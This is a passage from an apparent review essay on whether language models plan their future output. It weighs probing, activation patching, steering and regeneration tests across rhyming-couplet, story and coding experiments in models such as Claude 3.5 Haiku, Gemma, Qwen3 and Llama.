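Another small network predicted the model's next ten moves all at once from its activations. Before the model had written any reasoning, the small network got the next move right 41.5 per cent of the time and the first five all right 7.3 per cent of the time. After the reasoning, it did better on the next move, at 66.5 per cent, but worse on sequences of five or more. Random guessing would get five moves right only about 0.1 per cent of the time, but routes aren't random. They often continue in the same direction and seldom double back, so the small network could beat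 guessing by learning what routes usually look like.

Activation patching gave little evidence of planning. Arghal and colleagues replaced the model's activations with ones from grids where the model or the goal was in a different place, and its moves changed only when they replaced every layer at once. The model's behaviour with the keys is better evidence of planning than anything they found in its activations.

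### Block's lookup table

The obvious objection to the behavioural view is that a system might behave perfectly without working anything out. Block (1981), in *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, imagines a team of programmers who write down every sensible conversation that two people could type in an hour. A machine stores them all. When someone types a sentence, the machine finds the conversations that begin with it, picks one and types the next line. It would talk as sensibly as a person, but Block thinks it has "the intelligence of a toaster", because the programmers did all the thinking. (Philosophers often call this machine Blockhead, but it isn't Chapman's block-copying circuit.)

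A similar machine could store the best move for every position in every grid. An observer who treated it as a planner could predict its moves perfectly without reading the table. The behavioural view therefore implies that the machine plans, even though it never considers where a move leads. Block describes a comparable case in which a man called Jones plays two chess grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other, and seems brilliant to anyone who sees only his moves.

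Behaviourists can reply that no such machine could exist. Block estimates that his table would need 10^1500 conversations, more than there are particles in the universe. In *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test*, McDermott (2013) allows for longer and more varied remarks and estimates that the table would need about 10^17,500 entries. He mentions other philosophers who conclude that a behavioural test needs to work only in the actual world, where nobody will ever encounter such a machine.

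Block answers that an imaginary machine is enough to refute a claim about what intelligence is. If the behaviourist amends the claim to require a machine of reasonable size, or one that avoids an explosion of stored cases, the claim is no longer only about behaviour. This answer seems right, and it applies equally to a definition of planning.

The reply that a lookup table would be too large works much better as a guide to evidence. A 15-by-15 grid in which any square can be wall or floor has about 5 × 10^67 possible layouts, and a model with 20 billion parameters can't store a move for each. Consistent success on new grids would therefore rule out a lookup table, and behaviour may also help to rule out compact rules. For example, someone who keeps one hand on the wall will get through a maze that has no loops, but will walk into dead ends that a planner would avoid.

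Block's *Behaviorism and psychologism* argues that the machine's internal processing, rather than its linguistic behaviour, shows that it isn't intelligent. McDermott questions this conclusion. He suggests that the machine's table could come from automatically transforming a program that models a human mind. If the original program has mental states, he argues, one can't simply assume that the transformed version lacks them.

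McDermott's argument is less persuasive for planning than for intelligence. The transformed program might still be intelligent, but any planning was finished before anyone consulted the table, much as a driver can follow a route from memory without planning it again.

### Why findings about activations need behaviour

If Block is right, behaviour can't settle whether a system plans, and researchers have to look inside it. But Friedman and Duede argue that what they find there is hard to interpret unless they study behaviour first. They borrow an example from neuroscience, where critics doubted that anyone could discover flight by studying an ostrich feather. A person has to know that birds fly before asking what feathers contribute to flight.

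A more detailed example is a fish that senses its surroundings with a weak electric field. Researchers had mapped how its nervous system responds to signals that cover the whole body. When they watched the fish hunt, they saw that such signals mostly come from other fish, while prey produces local ones. They then applied local signals and discovered a filtering mechanism they had missed in the earlier experiments.

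Friedman and Duede apply this to Williams's doubts about commitment in rhyming couplets. Williams took the simultaneous influence of two possible rhymes as a sign that the model isn't committed to either. But people committed to one plan often carry it out in a way that keeps a second one open, so the same activations could indicate either a lack of commitment or a sensible backup. A researcher could test this by making the first rhyme unsuitable partway through the line. If the words already written suit the second rhyme unusually well across many poems, the backup explanation becomes more plausible.

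This argument supports using behaviour to interpret activations, but it doesn't support the claim that planning is only behaviour. Research on rats combines behavioural and neural evidence. Certain cells in a rat's hippocampus, a part of the brain involved in memory, fire when the animal is in particular places. Kuperwajs and colleagues describe how, when a rat pauses at a fork in a maze, this activity sweeps ahead along the paths it could take. Researchers can read these sweeps as routes because they know where each cell normally fires, and they have reason to connect them with planning because the sweeps closely match where the rat goes next.

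## Is it enough that the future output can be read from the activations?

The sweeps in a rat's hippocampus are good evidence of planning partly because they predict where the rat goes next. Many studies of language models rely on similar evidence. A researcher trains a probe on a model's activations and finds that the probe predicts text the model hasn't written yet. Researchers disagree about what this shows.

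*ParaScopes* (Pochinkov, Volkova et al., 2025) adopts what it calls the Decodability Hypothesis, under which a model plans a paragraph if someone can decode information about the paragraph before the model writes it. *Emergent Response Planning in LLMs* (Dong, Zhou et al., 2025) similarly concludes that a model plans its response if a probe on the prompt's activations can predict some property of the response. Hanna and Ameisen object that successful decoding shows only that the output is predictable, as the output of a model that always counts in twos would be.

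The Decodability Hypothesis has the advantage that anyone can test it without first deciding how a plan would work. But Pochinkov and colleagues admit that a powerful probe might infer a plan that isn't there.

A language model computes its activations from the text so far, so a probe can't reveal anything about the future output that the text and the weights didn't already imply. It can show that the model has partly predicted its later output and that the result can be read from the activations. To show even that, the probe has to predict the output better than a good guess from the text alone.

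### From the next few words to the next few events

In *Future Lens*, Pal, Sun and colleagues (2023) tried to read several upcoming tokens from the activations at a single layer and position of GPT-J-6B, an open model with 28 layers. For example, they copied the activations at "in" from a run on "Madison Square Garden is located in" into a run on an unrelated prompt. If the second run continues with "New York City", the copied activations must have carried information about more than the next word. The method worked best when the researchers trained the second prompt to bring out this information. It then identified the token after next about 48 per cent of the time, compared with 20.1 per cent for guessing from the preceding token alone.

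Pal and colleagues didn't call this planning, and their test conditions may have raised the accuracy figure. They tested only places where GPT-J had predicted the next token correctly, which probably favours predictable text. They also supplied the tokens in between, so when the model had to produce "City", its input already contained "New York". The trained prompt may have contributed by completing common phrases, so a fairer baseline would use the same prompt without the copied activations. Famous names don't explain the result, though, because accuracy was slightly lower on names than on other text.

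Pochinkov and colleagues tried to read further ahead, decoding whole paragraphs. They took the activations of Llama-3.2-3B, a small open model from Meta, at the blank line before a paragraph, and trained a linear map from these to a vector that another program could turn into text. The decoded text averaged 0.55 on a measure of similarity to the real paragraph. A model given only the paragraph's first five tokens scored 0.50, and one given nothing scored 0.20. The decoded text was usually about the right subject but rarely included the right details. Decoding an outline of the whole response worked less well.

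The prompts in this experiment specified a title and a list of topics, so the activations at the blank line might contain the next subject because the model had already read about it. The baselines can't rule this out because they were given neither the prompt nor the earlier paragraphs. In another experiment, Gemma-2-9B wrote about one topic and then a second. Text decoded from its activations had little to do with the second topic until the blank line between the two (similarity rose from 0.12 just before the line to 0.48 at the line), so if this is a plan, the model makes it just before starting the second topic.

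*Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (Jung, Kim and colleagues, 2026) included the missing comparison with the text. Four open models, with 24 to 32 billion parameters, each wrote 500 stories. Another language model picked out the main events and labelled each by whether it changed a character's inner state, a relationship, or the outside world. At the end of each event, probes predicted the types of the events that followed, and in every model the probes beat the base rates for at least the next four events.

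The researchers then trained the same kind of probe on a numerical summary of the text so far, produced by a separate model. The probes trained on activations predicted the next event better than this text-only probe did, but were not reliably better for any later event. Later events can be predictable from the text itself. If two friends have quarrelled, for example, any reader can guess that their relationship will change again before the story ends. Without the comparison, the activation probes' success four events ahead would have looked like evidence of a long plan. A better text-only predictor might shrink even the advantage at the next event.

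Jung and colleagues also steered two of the models with the direction their probe had learned for changes in relationships. In OLMo, adding the direction at a fairly high strength raised the share of such events by 17 percentage points, and subtracting it lowered the share by 24. Gemma's probes were the most accurate, but both adding and subtracting the direction in Gemma reduced the share and often ruined the text. So an accurate probe doesn't guarantee a direction that controls the story. The OLMo result shows that the direction can affect what the model writes. But the researchers added it at every token, so the result doesn't show that OLMo normally uses this information to prepare for a later event.

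The task also affects how far ahead the information reaches. *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) measured how much a model's activations before its first output reveal about each later token. The information faded steadily with distance when the model generated strings from a formal grammar, but when it had to find a path, the activations carried a comparatively large amount of information about tokens further ahead.

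### Pre-caching and breadcrumbs

Suppose a probe finds information about later tokens that no simple baseline explains. *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?* (Wu, Morris and Levine, 2024) distinguishes two reasons why the network might have it. In pre-caching, the network computes something now that will help only with a later token. In breadcrumbs, the network computes whatever helps with the next token, and this happens to help later as well. An example of breadcrumbs is a model that works out that a story's narrator is a child, which helps it predict the next word and probably most of the words after it.

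They separated the two by changing how a network learns. Training adjusts a network's weights to reduce its loss, a measure of how badly it predicts each token. Let ℓ_j be the loss at position j, and θ_i the weights as the network uses them at position i. (The weights are the same everywhere, but it helps to track their effects separately.) Ordinary training adjusts the weights using the sum

Σ_i Σ_{j ≥ i} ∂ℓ_j/∂θ_i

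The terms with j > i reward the network for computing something at position i that reduces the loss later on. In what they call myopic training, Wu and colleagues kept only the terms with j = i. A myopic network can still read its earlier activations, but training never rewards those activations for being useful later. If it predicts almost as well as an ordinary network, breadcrumbs are enough. The difference in loss between the two networks is called the myopia gap, and a large gap means that pre-caching matters.

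Wu and colleagues first tested the method on an artificial task they designed to require pre-caching. At each position, a two-layer network received a number x. It usually had to return x, but sometimes it had to return the sum of sin(10x) over the previous ten numbers. Calculating ten sines at once is hard for such a small network, so it does better to calculate each one as its number arrives, before the result is needed. In one version, the ordinary network's error was 0.003 and the myopic network's was 1.03, not much better than the 1.26 from always answering zero. A probe also found the sine of the current number in the ordinary network's first layer.

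On real text, the gap was small. A 124-million-parameter GPT-2 reached a loss of 3.28 with ordinary training and 3.40 with myopic training, compared with 5.33 for a version that could see only the current token. The myopic network therefore kept about 94 per cent of the benefit of seeing earlier text, although it had not been trained to prepare for later tokens.

The gap grew with size in a second set of models, which had up to 2.8 billion parameters. Those models started from weights produced by ordinary training, so the myopic versions may have kept some pre-caching from that training. All the training passages were only 64 tokens long. The results make breadcrumbs a good explanation for much of what probes find in small models, but they provide little evidence about models hundreds of times larger.

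Pre-caching isn't the same as planning, however. The network that stores sines prepares for a later calculation without representing any later output. Conversely, Hanna and Ameisen's "accountant" features help a model choose "an", the next token, so even myopic training could reward them. They would count as breadcrumbs, yet Hanna and Ameisen have good reason to call this a simple form of planning. The distinction between pre-caching and breadcrumbs concerns why a network has information about the future. It weakens the argument from decoding to planning, because a probe could find plenty of such information even in a network that never learned to prepare for anything.

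### Predicting a response from its prompt

Dong and colleagues make the most ambitious claims for decoding. They recorded activations at the end of a prompt, before the model had written anything, in four chat models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and in the base models behind them. Small nonlinear probes then predicted six things about the response:

- its length
- the number of steps in a solution to a maths problem
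- which animal would appear in a story
- which option the model would choose in a multiple-choice question
- whether its answer would be correct
- whether its verdict on a factual statement would match the truth

For the chat models, the rank correlation between predicted and actual length was between 0.80 and 0.85, where 1 would mean that the probe ranked every response correctly. For the number of steps, it was between 0.67 and 0.82. Both fell to between 0.47 and 0.66 when the researchers tested the probes on a different collection of prompts, so only part of what the probes had learned applied beyond the first collection. Probes for the other four properties beat random guessing.

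Dong and colleagues required that the first token of a response not reveal the answer. In the multiple-choice task, for example, the model had to explain its reasoning before it chose. Without this requirement, if a model answered some questions in French and others in English, a probe could tell "oui" from "yes" just by detecting the language of the first word.

This doesn't stop a probe from relying on clues in the prompt. Anyone reading the two questions can tell that one about why the oceans matter will usually get a longer answer than one about the capital of France. Similarly, a complicated maths problem needs more steps than a simple one. The probes for correct answers are the least convincing evidence of planning, since a probe may predict a mistake by detecting that the question is hard, and the model presumably hasn't planned to get it wrong. Random guessing is therefore too weak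 a baseline for any of these properties.

The animal task is a better test because the prompt doesn't name the animal. The prompt gives the first sentence of a story and asks for one more that introduces a new animal character. Hanna and Ameisen repeated this experiment and, for Llama-3-8B, found accuracy similar to what Dong and colleagues had found. The probe scored between 0.6 and 0.7 in every layer but the first, while random guessing among the four animals would score about 0.25. Probes on two of the Qwen3 models scored nearly as well, and those on the others did worse.

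Hanna and Ameisen then tested whether the models used the information the probes had found. They paired each prompt with another that had led to a different animal, and at every layer they replaced the activations at the end of the first prompt with those from the second. This was bound to change the first token of the continuation, because the model produces that token from those activations. But the story switched to the second prompt's animal in fewer than 10 per cent of cases, and in most cases the animal didn't change.

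This is strong evidence against Dong and colleagues' interpretation of the animal probes, but it doesn't rule out a plan. Llama-3-8B, the only model that both groups tested, responded to the patch more than the others. The patch also left the rest of the prompt in place, so the model could have worked out the original animal again from the story's first sentence. Hanna and Ameisen still think planning is unlikely here, because the words before the animal, such as "small, curious" before "fox", do little to license that animal. Dong and colleagues leave the question of cause to future work.

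### Reading the rhyme at the line break

Ma and Rui probed for a rhyme and then, on the same task, intervened where the probes had detected it. They tested 14 open models from the Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 families, ranging from 0.6 billion to 70 billion parameters.

As a control, they first had the models continue ordinary passages from a large text collection. They trained linear probes on 1,000 of these to predict the token a fixed number of steps ahead. Accuracy fell steadily with distance. At eight tokens ahead, the probes did no better at any layer than a baseline that used only token frequencies.

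For the couplets, Ma and Rui had each model write a second line for each of 1,200 first lines written by Claude Sonnet 4.6. The rhyme came on average eight tokens after the line break. The probes had failed at that distance on ordinary text, but probes at the line break predicted the rhyme far better.

This comparison shows that activations don't generally reveal the text eight tokens ahead, but it isn't a fair baseline for the couplets. If the first line ends in "fright", few words can end the second, and ordinary text seldom offers such a strong clue. A probe could score well by detecting "fright" in the activations and predicting "night".

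Ma and Rui's comparison between positions is more informative. Probes at the last word of the first line and at the line break did much better than probes on the words of the second line, even though those words are closer to the rhyme. In Gemma-3, the difference in accuracy between the line break and the next position grew from 0.11 in the smallest model to 0.38 in the largest. In the other two model families, only the larger models showed a clear difference. The larger models therefore seem to collect information about the rhyme at the line break, though they may not use it.

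### Only one model used it

Ma and Rui wrote five pairs of first lines that differed only in the last word, such as "She felt a sudden sense of fright" and the same line ending in "fear". They patched activations from the second version into a run on the first, at one layer and position. They generated 20 new lines for each pair at every layer and counted how many rhymed with the second version's last word. In one successful case with "fear", the model wrote "and hoped that someone would appear".

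In Gemma-3-27B, replacing the activations at the last word was very effective in the early layers, but the effect fell sharply around layer 30 of 62. At the same depth, replacing those at the line break began to work. The effect there peaked at layer 33, where 63 per cent of lines took the new rhyme. In every other model, patching the line break did almost nothing at any layer. Replacing all the layers at once gives the same picture:

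| Model | New rhyme after patching the last word | New rhyme after patching the line break |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 76% | 1% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 85% | 67% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 75% | 2% |

Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B show most clearly that decoding isn't enough. Probes could read the rhyme from both models' activations at the line break, but changing those activations hardly affected what the models wrote. Size alone can't explain this, because Llama-3.1-70B is more than twice as large as the model that did use its activations at the line break.

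Five pairs of lines is a very small sample. Generating 20 lines per pair gives a better estimate of the rate for those pairs, but can't show what the rate would be for others. At layer 33 the rate ranged from 40 to 90 per cent across pairs, and the 95 per cent confidence interval for the average was 48 to 78 per cent.

The difference between the models is better supported than the exact rate. Ma and Rui repeated the experiment with steering, calculating the steering directions from 100 first lines for each of ten rhyme groups. At the line break, steering in layers 30 to 40 of Gemma-3-27B changed the rhyme 85 to 95 per cent of the time, but steering had no clear effect in Qwen3-32B or Llama-3.1-70B.

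### Five attention heads

Ma and Rui also looked for the components that carry information about the rhyme to the line break in Gemma-3-27B. Replacing the output of any single attention head there had no measurable effect, so they ranked the heads in layers 27 to 45 by how strongly each attended from the line break to the last word of the first line. The top three gave that word at least 95 per cent of their attention.

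Replacing the outputs of the top three heads together still did almost nothing, but replacing those of the top five changed the rhyme 46 per cent of the time. In a stricter test of the route, the researchers changed only the activations at the last word, recorded what the five heads then passed to the line break, and inserted just those outputs into an otherwise normal run. This changed the rhyme 57 per cent of the time, about nine-tenths of the effect of replacing everything at the line break in the best layer. Randomly chosen heads had no effect, and neither did the network's other type of component, which processes each position separately.

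This is good evidence that the five heads carry the rhyme from the last word to the line break, but weaker evidence that they are the only important ones. Strong attention is only a rough guide to what a head contributes, and the test used the same five pairs of lines. Adding more heads reduced the effect, to 32 per cent with fifteen, and Ma and Rui don't fully explain why.

Even in Gemma-3-27B, what the heads carry may be less than a plan. Ma and Rui counted any word with the new rhyme as a success, so the activations at the line break might represent "something that rhymes with fright" without representing "night". The model would then have copied a requirement from the first line but still have to find a word that meets it. Replacing "fright" with "fear" at the end of the first line also changes the rhyme in nearly all the larger models, so under Ma and Rui's definition that last word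 is a causally active planning site too. But this may only mean that the model uses the first line when it has to produce a rhyme.

### What would settle it

A better probe would predict something that the last word of the first line doesn't reveal. Suppose a researcher collects many first lines that all end in "fright", and the model ends some of its second lines with "night" and others with "sight". Recognising "fright" wouldn't help predict which word the model will use. The probe at the line break should predict this more accurately than both a probe trained on shuffled labels and a strong predictor that sees only the text. The text-only comparison is still necessary because a first line about the moon, for example, makes "night" more likely.

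The researcher should then intervene at the layer and position where the probe succeeded, replacing the activations in a poem that would have ended in "night" with those from a poem on the same subject that ended in "sight". As a control, the replacement could come from another poem that ended in "night". If the new line ends in "sight" much more often with the "sight" activations than with the control, then at the line break the model had information about a particular word, and that information can determine what it writes.

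Even then, the line break might affect the rhyme only when someone alters the activations there. To check, a researcher can change "fright" to "fear" in the early layers while holding the activations at the line break at their original values. If the model still rhymes with "fright", it depends on the line break in normal use, whereas switching to rhyming with "fear" shows that it can get the rhyme from elsewhere. When a patch fails, the researcher should repeat it with the rest of the first line hidden from later words, since the model may have recovered the original answer from there.

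A probe that beats its baselines can be useful even if every intervention fails. Dong and colleagues suggest using predicted length to decide how much computing power to set aside for a response, and Pochinkov and colleagues hope to monitor a model before it writes anything. Both uses require only an accurate prediction, whether or not the model planned its output.

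## Does the represented goal shape the steps that lead to it?

A model could represent "rabbit" at the line break, write "rabbit" because of it, and still choose every word in between without regard to that ending. Similarly, someone who knows her speech will end with a toast, but doesn't think about the toast until she gets there, has a goal but has hardly planned the speech. To show that the goal shapes the steps, researchers have to change the represented goal and find that the words leading up to it change to fit the new one. Several groups have tried this, mostly with couplets, and their conclusions conflict.

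### "Rabbit" and "like a"

Lindsey and colleagues traced which features led Claude 3.5 Haiku to end a couplet with "rabbit". Important contributions came from the line break after "grab it", where features for the sound at the end of that phrase activated features for "rabbit" and "habit". The "rabbit" features later promoted the word itself. The researchers had expected the model to improvise, with features for sound and meaning combining just before the final word.

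They then traced "like" in the same way. The "rabbit" features fed into features that are normally active before phrases such as "like a", which suggests that the model was setting up a comparison that could end in an animal. Consistent with this, the model wrote a line about "a powerful habit" when they suppressed the "rabbit" features. "Powerful" suits "habit" much as "starving" suits "rabbit", so the intervention changed more than the last word, which is the kind of evidence that r → c requires.

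They also tried the intervention at each token in turn, subtracting the "rabbit" and "habit" features and adding a feature for "green" that they had found in another poem. It affected the final word only when they made it at the line break.

"On the Biology of a Large Language Model" tests whether the carrot poem was unusual by adding the "rabbit" or "green" feature in a random sample of 25 poems. The model ended its line with the added word in 70 per cent of cases. Without an added feature, it followed "The silver moon casts its gentle light" with "Illuminating the peaceful night". With "green" added, it wrote "Upon the meadow's verdant green", which loses the rhyme but leads up to its last word very well. A poem about a bot named Claude gives weaker evidence that the goal shaped the line. The model wrote "who tried to be helpful and green", where almost any adjective would have fitted as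 well.

The 70 per cent figure counts only last words, so it measures r → g. The evidence that the rest of the line adapts comes from the carrot poem, for which Lindsey and colleagues sampled 500 lines per intervention, and from a handful of printed examples. They also found features for a planned word in only about half of the poems they studied. Their transcoder may have lacked features for the other words, or the model may not always plan. Outsiders can't check either explanation because the model is closed. The experiments therefore show that Claude 3.5 Haiku sometimes writes towards an ending, but not how often.

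### Articles and couplets in Qwen3

Hanna and Ameisen looked for the same thing in five open Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. They first tested the choice between "a" and "an". Most English nouns take "a", so a model can do well on those nouns by defaulting to "a", without looking ahead. All five models wrote "a" correctly more than 80 per cent of the time, but only the largest did as well when the noun required "an". The two smallest always wrote "a".

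Not knowing the noun doesn't explain the failures. On the similar task of choosing "is" or "are" before a number, the small models could do the subtraction that gives the number but still wrote phrases like "there are 1 dog".

Hanna and Ameisen then tested whether features for the coming noun affected the article. When they set these features to zero in cases the models had got right, "an" became less likely and "a" was hardly affected. When they multiplied the features by five in cases the models had got wrong, "an" became much more likely, even in the models with 4 and 8 billion parameters. Multiplying randomly chosen features didn't help. This pattern makes sense if a model writes "a" by default and needs information about the noun only when "an" is correct.

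The smaller models therefore had some of the mechanism before they could use it reliably. The mechanism also didn't extend to every similar task. In Spanish, where the gender of the noun determines whether to write "el" or "la", the models had few features for the upcoming noun, and intervening on those features had little effect. Hanna and Ameisen suggest that models learn to plan piecemeal, starting with tasks common in their training text.

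Hanna and Ameisen tested couplets using 985 first lines. The largest model produced a rhyme about 60 per cent of the time, but they found little sign of planning at the start of the second line. Near the end of that line, features that mark the approaching end of a line of verse became active. These made the model attend back to the end of the first line and bring forward features for its sound. The model therefore seems to retrieve the sound it needs to rhyme with late in the second line, rather than choosing a rhyme in advance.

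To test this by steering, they multiplied the features for the first line's rhyme sound by −3 at the end of that line and added the features for a different sound at seven times their usual strength. The largest model then produced the new rhyme about 40 per cent of the time, and the words leading up to it often changed too.

Hanna and Ameisen also tested whether the changed words helped lead to the new rhyme. They deleted the last word of both the original second line and the steered one, then had the models complete each line while steering them towards the new rhyme. If the steered line had prepared for that rhyme, the models should have produced it more often from that line, but they did so about equally often from both. When Hanna and Ameisen kept the steered line but stopped steering, the models returned to the original rhyme in nearly 60 per cent of cases. So steering usually changed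 the words without making them lead to the new rhyme.

The two largest models did slightly better, and in a small minority of couplets tracing revealed features for a specific word, such as "night", shortly before the model wrote it. Hanna and Ameisen added such features while the models continued 100 children's stories. The larger models sometimes built a fitting phrase around the word, such as "in the night", but few outputs contained the word, adapted to it and stayed coherent. This looks like planning over a short phrase rather than a whole line.

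### Taking away the first line

Maar and colleagues were much more positive, concluding that planning is present from 1 billion parameters upwards. They tested 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters, including several from the Qwen3 family. Their main evidence is the regeneration test, in which the model regenerates the last word of a second line without seeing the first line.

The line about "enduring every trick", for example, followed a first line that ended in "brick", so any word that rhymed with "brick" counted as a success. They took the chance level to be the average rate at which such lines produced words from other rhyme groups. They tested ten rhyme groups, with 1,000 couplets in each, and every model beat chance. They then repeated the test on lines written under steering. For instance, Gemma-2-9B had written "Soaring above where true joy will sing", but when steered towards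 rhymes with "night", it wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light". Steered lines led to their new rhymes nearly as often as ordinary lines led to the original ones.

Unlike counting rhymes, the test can show whether steering changes more than the last word of a line. If steering changed only that word, deleting it would remove the whole effect, and the rest of the line would be no more likely than any other line to lead to the new rhyme. But "Bathed in a golden" is clearly more likely to lead to "light" than "where true joy will" is.

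The subject of a poem could also produce this result without any planning. A first line that ends in "night" is often about darkness or stars, so a second line on the same subject may well end in "light" or "bright". Comparing the result with other rhyme groups doesn't remove this effect. The steered lines are better evidence because their first lines are about something else. But the steering direction is an average over lines that end in words such as "light" and "night", so it may encode some of their meaning as well as their sound. It could then make the model write about golden things first, which would make "light" a likely next word. A researcher could test this by building the direction from lines that end in "kite", "polite" and "bite".

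The test also deletes only one word, so it can't show how early the preparation began. Maar and colleagues studied this in Gemma-2-9B and found two attention heads that carry much of the effect. In four couplets, copying these heads' outputs from a steered run into an unsteered one reproduced 59 to 93 per cent of the shift in the model's preference between two continuations. In the couplet about the house, the continuations diverged after "enduring", where the steered model preferred "sun and rain" to "every trick". The heads attended to the end of the first line throughout the second line, but they mostly affected word choice towards its end. This looks more like the short-range planning that Hanna and Ameisen found in larger Qwen3 models than a plan for the whole line.

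Maar and colleagues also studied answers to questions. At the end of a question, they steered the model from an answer such as "elephant" towards one such as "whale". This made "an" less common and "a" more common in all 23 models.

A harder version used Gemma-3-27B and a question about how many keys are left when 4 out of 7 are lost. Steering towards the answer "1" made the model write "is" instead of "are" in 93 per cent of runs and "1" in 58 per cent. When the researchers supplied the word "is" themselves, the model never wrote "1", so the verb alone can't account for the wrong number. The effect was unusually strong for this question, however. Across the test questions whose answer was 3, steering changed the number only 9 per cent of the time.

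### A plan, or a record of the prompt?

Most of this steering took place at the last word of the first line. Maar and colleagues argue that if that position held no representation of the plan, steering there wouldn't change the later rhyme predictably. But the model may use the first line only when it has to produce a rhyme. Steering at "brick" would then have much the same effect as changing that word to "rain" in the prompt.

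Several results suggest that most models rely on the last word. Steering at that word usually worked best in the lower layers, where activations tend to represent the word itself. Steering at the line break had a pronounced effect only in Gemma-2-9B and Gemma-3-27B. Ma and Rui likewise found that nearly every model they patched kept relying on the last word.

A comparison of two features supports the same conclusion. In Gemma-2-9B, Maar and colleagues found a feature that was active on words that rhyme with "night". It was also active at the following line break, but not at the end of the second line, where no further rhyme was due. A similar feature in Llama-3.1-8B was active on the rhyming words but not at the line break.

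Even in Gemma-3-27B, the line break isn't the only source of information about the rhyme. Maar and colleagues prevented the words of the second line from attending to the first line's last word, to the line break, or to both. The model could still rhyme and lead up to its rhyme when only one was blocked, but did badly when both were. It scored highest on the regeneration test when neither was blocked.

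A record of "brick" can still help a model plan. If the model uses that record when it chooses "enduring" and "every", and chooses them because they lead to a rhyme, then the rhyme it needs later is shaping the words it picks now. The model would be working out the ending as it writes the line instead of storing it at the line break. The regeneration test can detect this wherever the model kept the information, because the test depends only on the finished line. So although steering at the last word is poor evidence of forward planning, the lines written under that steering can be good evidence of backward planning.

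A requirement that a line end in "-ight" gives a model no reason to write "golden" earlier in the line. For the planned ending to prompt "golden", the model must already represent something closer to the word "light" or the idea of it. Maar and colleagues tried to steer Gemma models between "light" and "night" at the line break, after a first line ending in "tight". This changed the chance of getting a particular word by at most 20 per cent in Gemma-2-9B and 50 per cent in Gemma-3-27B. Steering between whole rhyme groups had a larger effect. The line break in these models may therefore hold a fairly loose requirement that the model narrows to a specific word later.

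### A comma in a sorting program

Nainani and colleagues found no planning when Gemma-2-2B completed the couplet about the carrot with "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit." Features that promote "habit" affected the output only immediately before that word. Until then, the features that affected the output represented fragments of sound, such as "et", and compulsion, as in "had to grab".

The same model did meet their criteria on some programming tasks. One task was to sort a list of school subjects and marks by the second value in each pair, which is the mark. Gemma had written

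`return sorted(marks`

and would normally continue with

`, key=lambda x: x[1])`

Python counts from zero, so `x[1]` means the second item. The comma is useful only if the model is going to add an instruction about how to sort. At the word "sorted", Nainani and colleagues found a feature in Gemma that promoted the token "1" more than any other. When they subtracted this feature with a strength of 80, Gemma closed the bracket and ended the function.

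This meets all three of their conditions. The next token changed from a comma to a bracket, the tokens after it changed, and "1" never appeared. The altered program also fails its tests, because it sorts the subjects alphabetically. Nainani and colleagues conclude that the model wrote the comma because it was planning to write "1".

This case is better than the tetrahedral one because the model had already read the whole task when it reached "sorted". But the task says "second value", and the feature may represent that instruction instead of the token "1". If so, removing the feature would make the model lose the instruction about how to sort, and it would close the bracket because that is the default when there are no special instructions. The last word in a couplet raises the same problem.

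Asking Gemma to write the same program in the programming language Julia is a fairly simple way to separate the two explanations. Julia counts from one, so the second item is `x[2]`. If Gemma can write the program in Julia, a feature for the instruction should be active in both languages, whereas a feature for the planned token should be active only in Python.

A second task gives somewhat better evidence that the model wasn't merely confused. Gemma had to write code that forms the largest possible number from a list of digits, and it normally began with `digits.sort()`. When the researchers subtracted features for "sort", it wrote a coherent but incorrect program, a loop that found the largest single digit. But the plan was very short, since "sort" comes almost immediately after "digits".

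Of the 60 tasks, Nainani and colleagues classified 13 as planning and 11 as improvisation. They also gave these 24 to the base model, the version of Gemma not trained to follow instructions. It solved all 11 improvisation tasks but only 7 of the 13 planning tasks. The researchers suggest that instruction training refines planning that the base model already does. But the planning tasks may just have been harder, and there were only 13 of them.

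### Nothing happens at the line break

In *What Is the Minimum Architecture for Prolepsis?* (April 2026), Jacopin reported that the result from Claude had replicated in Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B. In one example, the third line of a poem ended in "about" and the fourth began "And found a hidden passage". At each position in the prompt in turn, Jacopin suppressed features for words that rhyme with "about" and added one for "around". Doing this at the last position raised the probability of "around" from about 5 in 100 million to 46 per cent. Doing it at any other position barely changed the probability, so the graph closely resembled the one for Claude.

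But the prompt stopped just before the rhyme, and the intervention worked at the position where the model was about to write the rhyming word, so no words leading up to it remained for a plan to shape. In July, Jacopin added a correction to the paper, saying that the intervention did work at a single position, as in Claude, but at a different one, and that further experiments had shown that the line break had no causal effect in these models.

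In the further experiments, published in September, the models had to write the whole line, and features added at the line break still failed to change its rhyme. Since the transcoders might have missed the relevant features, Jacopin also ran a test without them, replacing all the activations at the line break, in every layer, with those from a nearly identical poem that had a different rhyme. The models used that rhyme in 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 without the replacement. The experiment was large enough to detect an effect of about 1.4 per cent.

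This is strong evidence that these models, all with fewer than 3 billion parameters, don't store at the line break a rhyme that later words depend on. They may still prepare for a rhyme in another way, because they still had access to the previous line's last word, and Jacopin didn't measure whether the earlier words in each line led up to its ending. Jacopin presents the result as limiting how far the finding about Claude extends, not as refuting it.

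### Why the verdicts differ

| Researchers | Models | Where they intervened in couplets | How they tested the words in between | Verdict on couplets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lindsey and colleagues | Claude 3.5 Haiku | Line break | Traced "like" and sampled new lines | The model often plans |
| Hanna and Ameisen | Qwen3, 0.6 to 14 billion parameters | End of the first line | Compared steered and original lines while still steering | The rhyme changes, but the line rarely prepares for it |
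| Maar and colleagues | 23 models, 1 to 32 billion parameters | Last word or line break | Deleted the first line and regenerated the last word | All the models plan to some degree |
| Nainani and colleagues | Gemma-2-2B | Positions where a feature promotes a later word | Checked whether any of them changed | The model improvises |
| Jacopin | Four models, 0.6 to 2.6 billion parameters | Every position, including the line break | Didn't test whether they suit the rhyme | The line break has no effect on the rhyme |

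Some of these conclusions conflict less than they appear to. Jacopin's result concerns the line break, and Maar and colleagues also found that most models make little use of it. The results would conflict only if changing the previous line's last word also had no effect on Jacopin's models. Jacopin's April paper did claim that planning was invisible without a transcoder, because six other methods had failed to redirect the rhyme when applied at the end of the prompt. After Maar and colleagues redirected the rhyme with a simple steering direction at the previous line's last word, Jacopin limited the claim to those six methods.

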